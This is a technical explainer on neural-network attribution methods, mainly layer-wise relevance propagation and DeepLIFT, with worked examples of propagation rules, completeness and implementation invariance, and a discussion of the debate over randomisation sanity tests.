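# Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT as discrete-gradient methods, and why their attributions depend on network implementation

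## Attribution, gradients and the properties asked of an explanation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Given a photograph and the score that a network computes for some label, each method assigns every pixel a number for how much it contributed to the score. Both methods pass the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, so the result can depend on how the layers are arranged. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) claimed that the two methods can therefore explain two networks differently even when both networks give the same output for every input, and they counted this as a fault. Whether two such networks can deserve different explanations depends on what an explanation ought to report, and the debate has mostly been framed in terms of derivatives and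 a few properties that a method may or may not have.

### Networks, attributions and reference inputs

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes the values $x_i$ of the units before it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ji}$, adds up the products together with a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. With the very common choice ReLU, which is the function $\max(x, 0)$, unit $j$ computes

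$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j).$$

Training fixes the weights and biases. After that the network is a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and one can ask about $f$ without looking at the units inside. A network with two inputs and two hidden units (units between input and output) is large enough to show how the calculations go:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3), \qquad y = 3h_1 - h_2.$$

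At the input $(2, 1)$ both hidden units have the value 3, and the output is $9 - 3 = 6$.

The attribution problem is to divide responsibility for such an output among the input features. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution at an input $x$, relative to a reference input, or baseline, $x'$, as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$. They justify the baseline by arguing that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause.

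A contribution in this sense differs from a rate of change. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of the capital that two investments will yield in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The coefficients show that the next dollar would yield almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But if an investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then relative to a reference of zero investment, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients a local attribution and the dollar amounts a global one. LRP and DeepLIFT produce global attributions.

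Zero is a natural reference for money, but for other data the choice takes some thought. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that presents DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use an all-zero image for handwritten digits, since the background of these pictures is zero. For DNA sequences they use the background frequencies of the four letters, or average the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition. For text they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros, though no actual text corresponds to that input.

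### The chain rule and backpropagation

The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$, each giving the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay put. For a function built in stages, the chain rule computes it from the derivatives of the stages. If an output $y$ depends on $h$, and $h$ on an input $x$, then

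$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x},$$

with one such term for each intermediate quantity if there are several.

In the small network at $(2, 1)$, both weighted sums are positive, so each ReLU has slope 1. Start at the output: $y$ changes by 3 per unit of $h_1$ and by $-1$ per unit of $h_2$. Going back one more layer and multiplying,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} = 3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 + (-1) \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 4, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} = 3 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) + (-1) \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = -5.$$

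Every term here belongs to one path from an input to the output. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient of a general network as the same kind of sum, in which each path contributes the product of its weights and its activation slopes. A large network has far too many paths to list. Backpropagation avoids listing them by computing the derivative of the output with respect to each unit of a layer once, then reusing those values for the layer before. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) places backpropagation within a wider family of techniques, which treat all numerical computations as compositions of elementary operations with known derivatives and combine those derivatives using the chain rule. Training needs the derivatives with respect to the weights, but the same backward pass also gives the derivatives with respect to the inputs,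 so computing a gradient for use in an explanation takes little computation.

Although the calculation goes through the layers, its result does not depend on them. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is the limit

$$\lim_{t \to 0} \frac{f(x_1 + t,\, x_2) - f(x_1,\, x_2)}{t},$$

and only outputs of $f$ appear in it. Suppose someone triples the weights going into $h_1$ and cuts its outgoing weight from 3 to 1. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(3z) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the output stays the same for every input. The hidden unit now has the value 9 at $(2, 1)$ where it had 3 before, and the factors on the path from $x_1$ are $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 6$ in place of $3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2$, but the product is 6 either way. Sundararajan and colleagues go so far as to say that the chain rule is essentially about this. Take $x$ as the input of a system, $y$ as its output and $h$ as an implementation detail; one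 gets the same derivative by going through $h$ as by ignoring it.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its graph has a corner. Any value from 0 to 1 is defensible there, as *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) explains, and software has to pick one. In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020), Bolte and Pauwels tested this in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. The expressions $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t) + t$ and the average of the two define the same function, but at $t = 0$ TensorFlow returned the derivatives 0, 1 and 1/2 respectively. The results differ because such software differentiates programs, and different programs can compute the same function. For programs that combine smooth functions in a smooth way, the result always equals the true gradient. For a broader class that includes ReLU networks,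 Bolte and Pauwels prove that it equals the true gradient almost everywhere, with the exceptions lying on the borders between regions.

### Gradient × input and the saturation problem

In the investment example, coefficient times value was the obvious measure of contribution. Gradient × input carries the recipe over to networks, with the derivative as the coefficient:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

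*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order Taylor approximation, a straight-line estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. The formula therefore implicitly uses an all-zero reference. In the small network at $(2, 1)$, the attributions are $2 \cdot 4 = 8$ and $1 \cdot (-5) = -5$. They add up to 3, but the output is 6 at $(2, 1)$ and 0 at $(0, 0)$. The missing 3 comes from the bias of $-3$ in the second hidden unit, which reaches the output through a weight of $-1$ and belongs to neither feature.

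The problem is easier to see when a function levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, and compare the input 2 with the reference 0.

| $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | $f(x)$ | slope of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so gradient × input gives $2 \cdot 0 = 0$. This is usually called saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues give a two-input example in which the output rises until $i_1 + i_2$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$, both derivatives are zero. Deleting features one at a time does not help either, because setting either input to 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged.

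Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves from $x'$ to $x$. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 on the first half of this path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, so the attribution is $2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. In the two-input network, with reference $(0,0)$, the second hidden unit is off for the first half of the path, where the gradient is $(6, -3)$, and on for the second half, where the gradient is $(4, -5)$. The averages are 5 and $-4$, so the attributions at $(2, 1)$ are 10 and $-4$, which do add up to 6.

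Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. On the saturation example, five points give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

An attribution depends on the reference as well as the formula. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compute integrated gradients for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ with two different references. With reference $(0, 0)$, each feature gets 1/2. With reference $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 1)$, since only the second feature has changed. Both results are correct, because they attribute the change in $f$ from different starting points. Any comparison between two networks therefore has to hold the input and the reference fixed, or it will include differences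 that come only from those choices.

### Completeness, Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance

There is no list of correct attributions to check a method against, so researchers often argue from axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms after finding that their empirical tests could not separate faults in the network from faults in the explanation.

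**Completeness** holds when the attributions add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The property is called summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT and efficiency in cooperative game theory, and LRP has a version called conservation. If the output at the reference is close to zero, the attributions divide up the output itself. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and a result of Bolte and Pauwels shows that this holds for ReLU networks whatever derivative the software uses at the corners. That choice can still change the split between features if the whole line from the reference to the input runs along a corner. For example, for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, a derivative of 0 at the corner gives the attributions $(0, 0)$ and a derivative of 1 gives $(1, -1)$, both with the correct total of 0. *A Rigorous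 Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) excludes such cases by assuming that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere on the path.

**Sensitivity(a)** concerns an input and a reference that differ in exactly one feature. If the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The saturation example is such a case, and gradient × input violates the axiom there. (A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), covers the opposite situation: a feature on which the function does not depend at all gets zero.)

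Completeness implies Sensitivity(a) for integrated gradients but not for attribution methods in general, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. In integrated gradients, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives zero to every unchanged feature, so if only one feature changes, the whole difference in output goes to it. Completeness alone does not guarantee this. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and only $x_1$ changes, from 0 to 1. The attribution $(0, 1)$ has the right total but credits the wrong feature. Ruling it out requires the further condition that unchanged features receive nothing, which Sarpong and Commey list separately as missingness. Sundararajan and colleagues nonetheless say that completeness already includes Sensitivity(a), and Sarpong and Commey repeat the claim.

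The remaining property, **implementation invariance**, requires that functionally equivalent networks receive identical attributions. Two networks are **functionally equivalent** if they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently inside, as with the small network above and its copy with the tripled weights. Agreement on a test set or at the input under study is not enough. In the notation of *Explaining Explanations* (2020), if $f = g$ then $\phi_i(x; f) = \phi_i(x; g)$ for every feature $i$ and every input $x$, where $\phi_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$.

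Implementation invariance constrains an attribution method only if the method can use more than the function the network computes. Lundstrom and colleagues define an attribution method as a rule that takes $x$, $x'$ and the function $f$. Such a rule is automatically invariant because it has no access to the layers. They add that one could widen the definition to include the implementation, and the axiom does constrain methods of that wider kind. *Explaining Explanations* gives the example of a technique that looks for interactions between features by inspecting a network's first layer, even though two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

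Sundararajan and colleagues justify the axiom by observing that attribution means assigning credit for an output to input features, without referring to implementation details. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that attributions that vary with such details may carry information about the architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues also raise a practical concern. A network with more parameters than its function needs can represent that function with two different sets of weights, and the random starting point of training may determine which set it ends up with. They think it undesirable for explanations to differ for this reason.

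## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides up an output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives every unit of a network, and finally every input feature, a share of the output called its relevance. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP and defined it as any procedure that meets a set of constraints. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and a result about one rule often fails for another.

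### The backward pass

The pass starts at the output unit, whose relevance is the output $f(x)$. Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to recordings of how people walk, removes that layer first and starts from the score. Bach and colleagues have in mind a classifier whose output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent, so that zero means complete uncertainty. The starting value is therefore already measured relative to complete uncertainty, and the user doesn't choose a reference input.

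From there each unit $j$ splits its relevance $R_j$ into messages, one for each unit $i$ that feeds it. The messages from $j$ must add up to $R_j$, and the relevance of $i$ is the sum of the messages it receives. It follows that every layer has the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots$$

This property is called conservation, and it is LRP's version of completeness. LRP passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, so a unit's output has the same relevance as the weighted sum behind it. In practice, people do this even for activation functions much smoother than ReLU.

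Conservation leaves the split itself wide open, as Bach and colleagues show with a deliberately bad example. Take a single unit whose two inputs contribute 4 and −2 to its weighted sum and whose bias is 1, so that its output is 3, and suppose its relevance is also 3. One could divide the 3 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions. The inputs then get 2 and 1. The total is right, but the second input gets positive credit for an output that it lowered. Bach and colleagues want the sign of a relevance to say whether the feature counted for or against the output, so they divide in proportion to the signed contribution. With $c_{ji} = w_{ji}x_i$ for the contribution of $i$ to $j$, the message from $j$ to $i$ is

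$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{c_{ji}}{\sum_k c_{jk}}\, R_j .$$

In the two-input network from the previous section, the hidden units contribute 9 and −3 to the output of 6 at the input $(2, 1)$, so their relevances are 9 and −3. The inputs contribute 4 and −1 to $h_1$, which has no bias, so its relevance of 9 splits into 12 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. The inputs contribute 4 and 2 to $h_2$, so its relevance of −3 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ gets 10 and $x_2$ gets −4, which sum to the output of 6.

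That calculation left out the bias of −3 in $h_2$. If one divides by the full weighted sum of 3 instead of by 6, then $h_2$ passes −4 to $x_1$, −2 to $x_2$ and +3 to its own bias. The attributions become 8 and −5, which is exactly gradient × input at this point. (The pair 10 and −4 matches integrated gradients with reference $(0,0)$, but one should not expect that in deeper networks.)

### One unit under five rules

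From here on, the bias counts as one more contribution unless the text says otherwise. A superscript plus keeps a number if it is positive and replaces it with zero if not, and a superscript minus does the reverse. With $z_j = \sum_k c_{jk} + b_j$, the basic rule, **LRP-0**, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ji}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

The formula breaks down when $z_j$ is zero. The **ε-rule** moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant:

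$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ji}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

A larger ε also shrinks all the messages, and the relevance that it removes goes nowhere, so conservation holds only approximately.

Large contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel and leave a small denominator under large numerators. The **γ-rule** gives extra weight to the positive contributions, which makes such cancellation rarer:

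$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ji} + \gamma c_{ji}^+}{\sum_k (c_{jk} + \gamma c_{jk}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+}\, R_j .$$

The **αβ-rule** treats the two signs separately and then combines them in fixed proportions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{c_{ji}^+}{\sum_k c_{jk}^+ + b_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{c_{ji}^-}{\sum_k c_{jk}^- + b_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

The condition on α and β preserves the total. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count, and the rule is called the **z⁺-rule**. The γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule as γ goes to infinity, a known result that Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) restate in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*.

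Here is the single unit again, with contributions 4 and −2, bias 1 and relevance 3. The last column shows the same calculation without the bias in the denominator.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Bias | Inputs if the bias is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 6, −3 |
| ε = 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 4, −2 |
| γ = 1 | 3 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 4, −1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4.8 | −3 | 1.2 | 6, −3 |
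| z⁺ | 2.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 3, 0 |

For γ = 1, the positive contribution doubles to 8 and the bias to 2, so the denominator is $8 - 2 + 2 = 8$ and the first input gets $\tfrac{8}{8} \cdot 3 = 3$. For α = 2 and β = 1, the first input makes up four fifths of the positive total and gets $2 \cdot \tfrac45 \cdot 3 = 4.8$. In the ε row, 0.75 of the relevance is missing because ε absorbs it.

The second input gets −3 in the αβ row because it is the only negative contributor, so it receives the entire negative share, $-\beta R_j$, whatever the size of its contribution. It would still have got −3 if it had contributed −0.01 instead of −2. The user fixes the balance between evidence for and against when choosing β, before seeing the unit. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant that sets β separately for each unit, capped at 3, and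 aims to match $\beta/(1+\beta)$ to the ratio of negative to positive contributions there.

The z⁺-rule avoids this by ignoring negative contributions. In the two-input network at $(2, 1)$, $h_2$ receives no relevance because it lowers the output, and $x_2$ receives none from $h_1$ because it lowers $h_1$. The attribution is $(6, 0)$, although both derivatives and both contributions of $x_2$ are non-zero.

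### What happens to the bias

Several later results depend on the choice in the table's last column, whether to count the bias. For LRP-0, counting it assigns the inputs relevances of 4 and −2, which are their contributions to the weighted sum. These total 2, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias, which heatmaps don't show. Leaving the bias out restores the total of 3 by multiplying both relevances by 1.5.

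The scaling can get much worse. Suppose the contributions are 1 and −0.9 and the bias is 3, so the unit's output and relevance are both 3.1. If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs get 1 and −0.9. Without the bias, the denominator is 0.1 and the inputs get 31 and −27.9. These still sum to 3.1, so a conservation check would not detect the problem. In a ReLU network with the bias included, a small denominator is usually harmless because the relevance arriving at a unit contains the unit's own small output as a factor, which cancels the denominator. This cancellation is not guaranteed when the bias is left out.

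Published work handles the matter in at least four ways:

- In a linear example, Bach and colleagues share the bias equally among the inputs. The unit in the table would then give 4.5 and −1.5.
- Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, absorb the bias into the weight matrix, which makes it an extra input.
- Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan keep biases when they run the network forwards and set them to zero in the backward pass for their αβ-type rule.
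- Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, prints a formula for the z⁺-rule with no bias in it, while his sample code for convolutional layers adds the bias to the denominator.

The claim that LRP-0 equals gradient × input in ReLU networks is therefore true of some programs called LRP-0 and false of others, as the two-input network showed.

### Why practitioners mix the rules

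Few people run one rule through a whole network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains classifiers of tissue images, uses the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the dense layer at the end, where every unit connects to every unit before it. In the convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image, it uses the αβ-rule. Binder, Weber and colleagues go further with VGG-16, a standard image classifier:

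| Part of the network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dense layers | LRP-0 |
| Convolutional layers | γ-rule, with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01 across the layers |
| Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring positions | shares in proportion to squared activations |
| First layer | a special rule for inputs with a bounded range |

The rules are chosen for different reasons at different layers. Near the output, the signed rules separate the evidence for different classes. Further down, LRP-0 produces noisy maps because the derivatives of a deep ReLU network vary erratically from one input to the next. Favouring positive contributions smooths these maps. The first layer needs its own rule because preprocessed pixel values can be negative, unlike the outputs of ReLU units.

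These reasons are sensible, but the user still has to pick a rule, and sometimes a constant, for every layer. Alber adds that even the earlier step of cutting the network into linear pieces "can be done in several ways and may result in different explanations".

### The deep Taylor justification

A theory could justify choosing certain LRP rules over others, and for years LRP's proponents pointed to deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2017. It starts from a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point $\tilde{x}$, a nearby input where the output is zero. If $f$ is linear between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$, the products $\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$ divide up $f(x)$ among the features.

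Taylor decomposition is difficult to apply to a whole network at once. The nearest root point may differ imperceptibly from the input, finding a better one can be a hard optimisation problem, and the gradient is noisy. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) describe a more general obstacle in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*: the regions in which a deep ReLU network is linear are tiny, which leaves almost no choice of root point. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one layer at a time. It treats each unit's relevance as a function of that unit's inputs, picks a root point for the layer, and passes the resulting products to the layer below.

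In this scheme, choosing a rule means choosing a root point. Different root points can produce three of the earlier answers for the unit with contributions 4 and −2 and bias 1.

If we lower only the first input until the weighted sum reaches zero, its contribution falls from 4 to 1, so it gets a relevance of 3 and the second input gets 0. This way of dividing the output is the z⁺-rule with the bias left out.

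Another way to reach a root point is to move both inputs along the straight line through zero. The weighted sum reaches zero when the contributions are −2 and 1. The differences from the original contributions are then 6 and −3, which is LRP-0 with the bias left out. But both inputs have changed sign, so if they are outputs of ReLU units, no image could produce that root point.

The root point can also be set at zero for every input, which gives LRP-0 with the bias counted. The differences are then 4 and −2, and the unit's value at the root, 1, is left over.

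Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points are chosen to be locally constant, so that they don't move when the layer's input changes slightly, the recursion reduces to gradient × input, or to gradient × (input − root) if the root is not zero. A single backward pass is then enough to compute the same attributions.

If the root points do move with the input, the theory places too few constraints on the explanation. The relevance of a layer includes the distance from its input to its root point. At the layer below, the recursion differentiates that relevance, and so it also differentiates the formula that determines the root point from the input. Taylor's theorem does not constrain this formula's behavior, and Sixt and Landgraf show that it can be chosen to produce any explanation.

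The theorem requires the root point and the input to lie in the same linear region. The usual efficient version of deep Taylor decomposition does not enforce this, and in a small network Sixt and Landgraf found a substantial number of samples whose root points lay outside the input's region. So the theory can explain the origin of the z⁺-rule, but it gives no reason to trust that rule over others.

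*Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the propagation rules a different foundation by recasting backward attribution as a two-player game on an extended version of the network's graph. It obtains gradients and the whole αβ family as integrals over the course of the game under particular equilibria. This puts the rules in a common framework but does not by itself determine which equilibrium a user should choose.

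### Why the z⁺-rule loses track of later layers

The z⁺-rule has a defect unrelated to its derivation. Sixt and colleagues write each step of the backward pass as a matrix, where column $j$ lists the shares of unit $j$'s relevance that go to the units before it. The whole pass is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the top. Under the z⁺-rule, the matrices have no negative entries.

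A small case shows what follows. Suppose each layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A relevance of 1 on the first unit becomes $(0.7, 0.3)$ one layer down, and a relevance of 1 on the second unit becomes $(0.4, 0.6)$. Two layers down, the results are $(0.61, 0.39)$ and $(0.52, 0.48)$. After five layers they are $(0.572, 0.428)$ and $(0.570, 0.430)$, so the result barely depends on where the relevance started. Each step averages non-negative columns, so the columns can only move closer together. In the limit they all point in the same direction, so the matrix has rank one.

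Negative entries can prevent this. With columns $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5)$, which also sum to one, the two starting points lead to $(16.5, -15.5)$ and $(-15.5, 16.5)$ after five layers. The results remain distinct, but their entries grow very large in magnitude.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one under mild conditions, and they find in simulations that the convergence is exponentially fast. Real networks are finite, and in convolutional layers the mixing starts out local, so they also measured how far the convergence goes in practice. They ran three tests with 200 validation images on a six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier whose skip connections carry activations past some of its layers.

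The random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using SSIM, an image-similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the z⁺-rule and the other converging methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For an image in the paper that contains both a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" look the same, and after normalisation they differ by only 0.000371 in total.

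They then replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down. The maps from the same methods barely changed, even when the randomisation reached convolutional layers.

Finally, they kept the network unchanged, put random relevance vectors into a late layer, and used cosine similarity to measure whether the results at the bottom of the network pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. Every modified backpropagation rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, though α = 5 with β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. For the z⁺-rule on the six-layer network, the median exceeded 0.999999. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, despite its negative entries.

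DeepLIFT passed because, although it tracks positive and negative relevance separately, negative weights in linear layers convert one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, positive and negative relevance each propagated through a separate chain of matrices, and the altered DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. LRP-0 passed because, with the bias counted, it is gradient × input, and the gradient's matrices have both positive and negative entries.

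Using different rules in different layers helps only partly. With LRP-0 in the dense layers and an αβ-rule in the layers below them, randomisation did change the maps for VGG-16, but mostly by making regions brighter or dimmer. The fine detail within each region did not change. In ResNet-50, the convergence remained global.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, replied that randomising a network from the top is a poor way to rank explanation methods. On three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 regions that each method rated highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Several versions of LRP did clearly better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which conflicts with the randomisation test, where those three methods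 look better.

Part of the conflict comes from SSIM. It includes the covariance of the two images as a factor, so two maps of unrelated noise score close to zero. A method that returned random pixels would therefore get a near-perfect score on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their good results.

The other part concerns what randomisation preserves. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake surface, the layers above cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the patch blank before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve still more. In ResNet-34, randomising one late convolutional layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. Large activations also tend to remain dominant after passing through random weights. If two equally large groups of units have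 activations that differ by a factor of ten, the paper's formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger.

These points are reasons not to treat the SSIM scores as a ranking, and Binder, Weber and colleagues claim only that. They accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation, and they would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no test.

The reply does not address the main finding of Sixt and colleagues. Their rank-one theorem does not rely on randomising the network or on SSIM, and neither does their test with random relevance vectors, which leaves the trained network unchanged. Noise cannot explain why the cat map and the dog map coincide. The blurring test is also easier for the z⁺-rule than it may look. Sixt and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs mostly show objects of a single class, and on such a photograph a map that marks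 the salient object will do well even if it would mark the same pixels for every class. It can be true both that LRP maps often mark the regions that matter to the network and that maps from the z⁺-rule give very little information about which class those regions support.

### Bounds on the size of LRP values

The shares in the αβ-rule have another consequence. Within each sign they are fractions between 0 and 1, and multiplying all the weights of a unit by ten changes none of them, as long as the bias stays out of the denominator. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan turn this into bounds. Start with a relevance of 1 at the output of a network with $n$ layers. Under the z⁺-rule every attribution lies between 0 and 1. For $\beta > 0$, with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$, the attributions lie within a range of width

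$$2^{\,n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} .$$

This expression contains no weights, whereas the matching bound for the gradient is a product of the weight norms of all the layers. For β = 1, each further layer multiplies the expression by four, and at 16 layers it reaches about 3.2 billion, so for deep networks it gives a tight guarantee only when β = 0. The γ-rule also has a bound if γ is large enough to limit the negative contributions to each unit. Whether γ is large enough depends on the network's activations, and therefore on its weights.

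The bounds matter when people average maps over many altered copies of an image, such as noisy ones. For all these methods, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, multiplied by a constant that depends on the width of the range. To test this, the paper compared averages over two separate batches of copies for each of 1,000 images. On ResNet-50 with 25 noisy copies per batch, the median distance between the two averages was 447 times as large for the gradient as for the z⁺-rule, and 69 times as large as for β = 1. Most of that gap came from differences in scale, and the ratios dropped to 2.2 and 1.0 after the averages were scaled to the same length.

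Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan regard independence from weight size as robustness, and they say it explains why LRP reacts so little to randomised layers, which Sixt and colleagues reported as a failure. A rule that cannot produce extreme values when weights are extreme also conveys less about those weights, and whether this is desirable depends on what the user wants to learn.

The supplement to the paper's 2026 conference version measures how well the maps track the network, using curves averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images that show how the output changes as one removes the most relevant parts of the image first. On ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny, the maps became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. For one SwinV2-Tiny example, the supplement presents γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1000 as appropriate. The VGG-16 recipe above used γ values from 1.0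 down to 0.01, so a setting that suits one architecture can be wrong by several orders of magnitude for another.

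## How DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input

DeepLIFT starts its backward pass from the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input that the user chooses, whereas LRP starts from the output itself. DeepLIFT then divides this difference among the input features. Shrikumar and colleagues designed it so that a feature can receive credit even where the gradient is zero.

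### Multipliers and their chain rule

DeepLIFT runs the network forwards twice, on the reference and on the input, and records the value of every unit both times. The symbol Δ stands for a unit's value on the input minus its value on the reference. Take the two-input network of the earlier sections, with reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(2, 1)$, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the weighted sums that enter its two ReLUs:

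| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $z_2 = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3$ | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $y = 3h_1 - h_2$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

For a unit $x$ and a later unit $t$, the contribution $C_{x \to t}$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT puts down to $\Delta x$. The contributions of a layer must add up to $\Delta t$, which is the summation-to-delta property. Dividing a contribution by the change that made it gives the multiplier:

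$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}.$$

A partial derivative has the same form, with infinitesimal changes in place of finite ones. DeepLIFT also combines multipliers in the way that backpropagation combines derivatives. If the inputs $x_i$ feed a layer of units $y_j$, and these feed $t$, then

$$m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t}.$$

To see that this rule preserves summation-to-delta, suppose that the property holds from the $x_i$ to each $y_j$ and from the $y_j$ to $t$. Then

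$$\sum_i m_{x_i \to t}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j \to t} \sum_i m_{x_i \to y_j}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j \to t}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta t .$$

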